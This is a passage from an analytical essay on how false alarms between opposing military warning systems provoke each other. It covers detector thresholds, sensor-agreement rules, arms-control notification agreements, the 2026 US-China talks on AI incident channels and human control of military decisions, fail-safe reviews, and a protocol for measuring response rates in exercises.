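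This also partly answers the objection about attacks kept below the threshold. A defender that judged each reading separately and allowed one false alarm per million readings would take more than 11,000 readings, on average, to detect the same attacker. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of 1 will still seldom catch an attacker who keeps the rise well below 0.5, but that attacker can achieve much less.

Whether A can wait for 14 more readings depends on how often they arrive. At one a second, the delay is 14 seconds, which is tolerable in many network attacks. At one a minute, it is 14 minutes, about half the flight time of a land-based missile.

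### When waiting makes the evidence worse

The delay formula assumes that quiet readings stay the same while the defender waits, but they change if A has already gone on alert and B has reacted.

Defender A might use a CUSUM detector with a d′ of 1 and a limit that should give at least a million quiet readings between false alarms. If B's alert raises A's readings by 0.4, the average time to a false alarm drops to about 800 readings. If it raises them by 1, as much as an attack would, A raises a false alarm after about 28 readings, as quickly as it would detect a real attack. Waiting for more readings doesn't help, because B's alert raises those too.

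A should therefore wait before it takes any visible step. Once on alert, it can subtract the rise in its readings that B's reaction would explain, but this makes real attacks harder to detect. In the worked case, B's alert raises A's readings by 1.5. If an attack produces readings averaging 3 whether or not B went on alert first, subtracting the full 1.5 cuts A's hit rate during B's alerts from 77% to 22%. B could exploit this by staging an alert and attacking during it. Subtracting only part of the rise is safer, preferably with a sensor that distinguishes alerts from attacks.

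### Making sensors agree

When two sensors must agree to raise an alert, their combined false alarm rate is the product of their individual rates only if their errors are independent. The table compares rules for combining sensors that each have a d′ of 3. The fourth column assumes that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that affects all the sensors at once. The last column assumes that an alert on the other side raises every sensor's readings by 1.5.

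| Rule for raising an alarm | Hit rate | False alarms per million, independent errors | False alarms per million, some shared errors | Response rate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor above 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 | 11,700 | 0.63 |
| Both of two above 2.27 | 59% | 140 | 1,300 | 0.15 |
| Both of two above 1.8 | 78% | 1,300 | 4,600 | 0.43 |
| Any two of three above 2.27 | 86% | 400 | 1,500 | 0.38 |

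Even a small share of common faults removes much of the benefit. With two sensors at 2.27, these faults make false alarms about nine times as frequent, and adding a hundred sensors with the same weakness would not eliminate those alarms. Engineers would do better to look for the source of the common faults, such as a shared computer or power supply.

Requiring two sensors to agree is also less effective against chains of alarms than against noise. Compared with one sensor, two sensors set at 1.8 cut spontaneous false alarms by a factor of nine but cut g by only about a third, because in a chain the other side's aircraft really are moving and both sensors detect them.

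If A uses a strict rule that requires both of its sensors to agree, B can prevent any alarm by blinding one of them. With a two-out-of-three rule, A would still detect 59% of attacks after losing a sensor. A could also treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, but then every broken satellite might cause a false alarm.

### Alerts that look defensive and expire

A can also choose reactions that B is less likely to misread. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggests, for example, that bombers kept in the air fly in patterns that obviously protect them and do not help them start an attack sooner. He generally favours forces that can wait out a crisis, survive an attack and retaliate, but are not especially good at striking first. Such forces may cost more. Each side also has to recognise what the other is doing, because spending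 meant to make a force slower and safer can look like an ordinary build-up.

Alerts should expire unless somebody has a good reason to renew them, because in the worked case each period of alert adds about 0.21 to g. The other side's alert should not count as a good reason by itself, or each side may stay on alert because the other has. A can stand down in stages, ending the visible measures first and continuing its private checks for longer. It should also vary the timing a little so that an attacker can't plan for the end of the alert.

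One side can sometimes stop chains of false alarms alone. If both thresholds are 1.77, each side's response rate is 1.07 and the loop gain is about 1.14, so alerts sustain each other. If only A raises its threshold, to 2.27, its response rate falls to 0.63. The loop gain is then 1.07 × 0.63, or about 0.67, so the chains die out.

But A's hit rate falls from 89% to 77%, while B benefits from the calm without raising its own low threshold. B might also take A's restraint for weakness. Schelling proposes restraint that continues only as long as the other side matches it. He points out that the nuclear powers had stopped testing weapons by 1960 without a formal agreement, because each expected the others to resume testing if it did. The arrangement was fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

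This kind of restraint works only if each side can see whether the other is complying, and neither can see the threshold in the other's software. Schelling thought that unwritten limits had to be simple and differ in kind rather than degree, like a border or a ban on one type of weapon. Two opponents are therefore more likely to sustain a rule such as "no bombers beyond this line" than one about how strong the evidence must be. They can publish where their aircraft will go and how long an alert will last while keeping the detection threshold secret.

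### Agreements to warn each other

Some measures need both sides' cooperation. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made the first major agreement about false alarms, the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each must tell the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also give notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory toward the other. In the terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the duty to report strange readings can turn a private misperception into a public one.

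A second agreement, from May 1988, requires a country to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches any land-based intercontinental missile or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must include the planned date, launch area and impact area. This helps with one common source of false alarms. Of the four American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980, one followed a Soviet training launch. Notice would not have prevented the other three, which followed a falling rocket body and two computer faults. Notice also helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, which probably did not happen with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

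An attacker could announce a test and then attack, but notice of one missile on one path accounts only for that missile. A defender that discounts only the expected launch gives the attacker little advantage.

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share data from their warning systems. Officers from both countries had already worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado over the previous New Year, in case the change of date confused their computers. Disputes over taxes and legal liability, and then worsening relations, kept the permanent centre from ever opening. It would have been most useful for a launch by a third country or a faulty sensor, when both governments had reason to tell the truth. Data from the suspected attacker are much weaker evidence that no attack is under way.

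### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the last step before a nuclear war but not the alerts through which one false alarm leads to another.

The US-China talks of 2026 came closer to the problem. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. After the two presidents met in Washington later that week, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported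 the same timetable from the White House. The two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the Chinese statement as light on details.

Officers from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) that one purpose was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The memorandum was moving slowly in mid-November because of disagreements within the American administration, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the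 Russian magazine *Profil*, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Because the agreement covers only "major" operations, an automated system could still disperse aircraft, jam a radar or block a network without a human being involved, and each of these could set off an alarm on the other side. People also approved the planned boarding of the Chinese ship that spring.

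Older, more routine arrangements may matter as much. While the presidents were in Shenzhen, officers in Shanghai reviewed how well the two countries were following their existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Such rules make ordinary behaviour more predictable, so an unusual movement is better evidence.

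An incident channel can lower the response rate only if its messages arrive before the alerts they explain have ended. Suppose A can tell B within one period that an alert was a mistake, and B believes A 80% of the time. B then reacts to most of A's alerts for one period instead of three, and g falls from 0.63 to about 0.29. If the message takes more than three periods, g stays at 0.63. Diplomats who need a day to arrange a call cannot interrupt two programs that react within seconds, though they may still prevent the next chain of alerts.

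B also needs a reason to believe the message, since a real attacker would send the same one. Schelling wanted opponents to agree beforehand on who would contact whom, what evidence each would need, and how inspectors could quickly reach a suspicious site. He also proposed stationing some Soviet observers around the United States in advance, who could look for themselves and report home during a scare. For computer attacks, opponents might similarly agree to exchange particular log records that both sides could check.

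### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also search its own systems for faults before they cause an alarm. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that every country with nuclear weapons should carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of how a country's nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

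According to Williams, AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before they rely on it. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision is not enough if that person depends on an AI assessment or has no time to question it.

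The American record supports the idea. Before June 1980, good inspectors might have asked why NORAD's test messages looked like real attack warnings and why its officers had no screen that showed what they were sending. But inspectors who review only one country's system can miss the danger that arises between two, so they would also have to ask how often an alert on one side provokes one on the other.

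### Measuring the response rate

Nobody has published a measured response rate for two opposing military systems. Peacetime records are a poor basis for an estimate, because alerts are rare and both sides may react to the same outside event. If a satellite fails and both go on alert, it may look as though one provoked the other. An exercise can separate these causes by creating alerts at random:

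1. Define what counts as an alert and how long afterwards a reaction still counts.
2. Run both sides' actual software on simulated sensor data, with the officers who would normally review its alarms.
3. Put A on alert at randomly chosen times, and choose an equal number of similar periods in which nothing happens.
4. Subtract B's alerts in the quiet periods from its alerts after A's, and divide by the number of alerts given to A. The result is B's response rate.
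5. Repeat the test in the other direction and multiply the two rates to get the loop gain.
6. Repeat everything under crisis conditions, with more forces moving, tighter deadlines and some broken sensors.

The closer the true response rate is to 1, the more trials it takes to show that it is below 1. If the number of reactions varies as in a Hawkes process and the true rate is 0.63, about 30 simulated alerts would usually give a 95% upper confidence bound of around 0.87. If the true rate is 0.9, it takes roughly 250 alerts to show that it is below 1. Software can run that many trials overnight, but officers cannot, and they will behave less naturally once they know that alerts keep coming.

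The organisers need the exact time of every alert on both sides, including those that officers cancelled. They also need the readings behind each alert, the thresholds in force and any outside event that both sides could see. They can then fit a mutually exciting Hawkes model to estimate how quickly reactions fade, which would help them choose when alerts should expire. They should repeat the exercise after any important software change, since an update can suddenly alter the response rate.

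Opponents are unlikely to show each other their thresholds. Each could instead bring sealed software to a neutral simulator that records only when alerts begin and end. Each side would still learn something from these records about how to provoke a reaction, so they might agree to be told only whether the loop gain stayed below a chosen limit, such as 0.5. If they will not cooperate, each can have a group of its own people, called a red team, play the opponent. A red team is easier to arrange but can only guess how the other side's software and officers would react, so its estimate of the loop gain should include a wide margin.

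The exercise must not cause the kind of false alarm it is meant to study. Simulated data reached NORAD's live screens in November 1979, and Able Archer led Soviet commanders to arm real aircraft. The organisers should keep the simulator physically separate from working warning systems and tell the other side the dates in advance.
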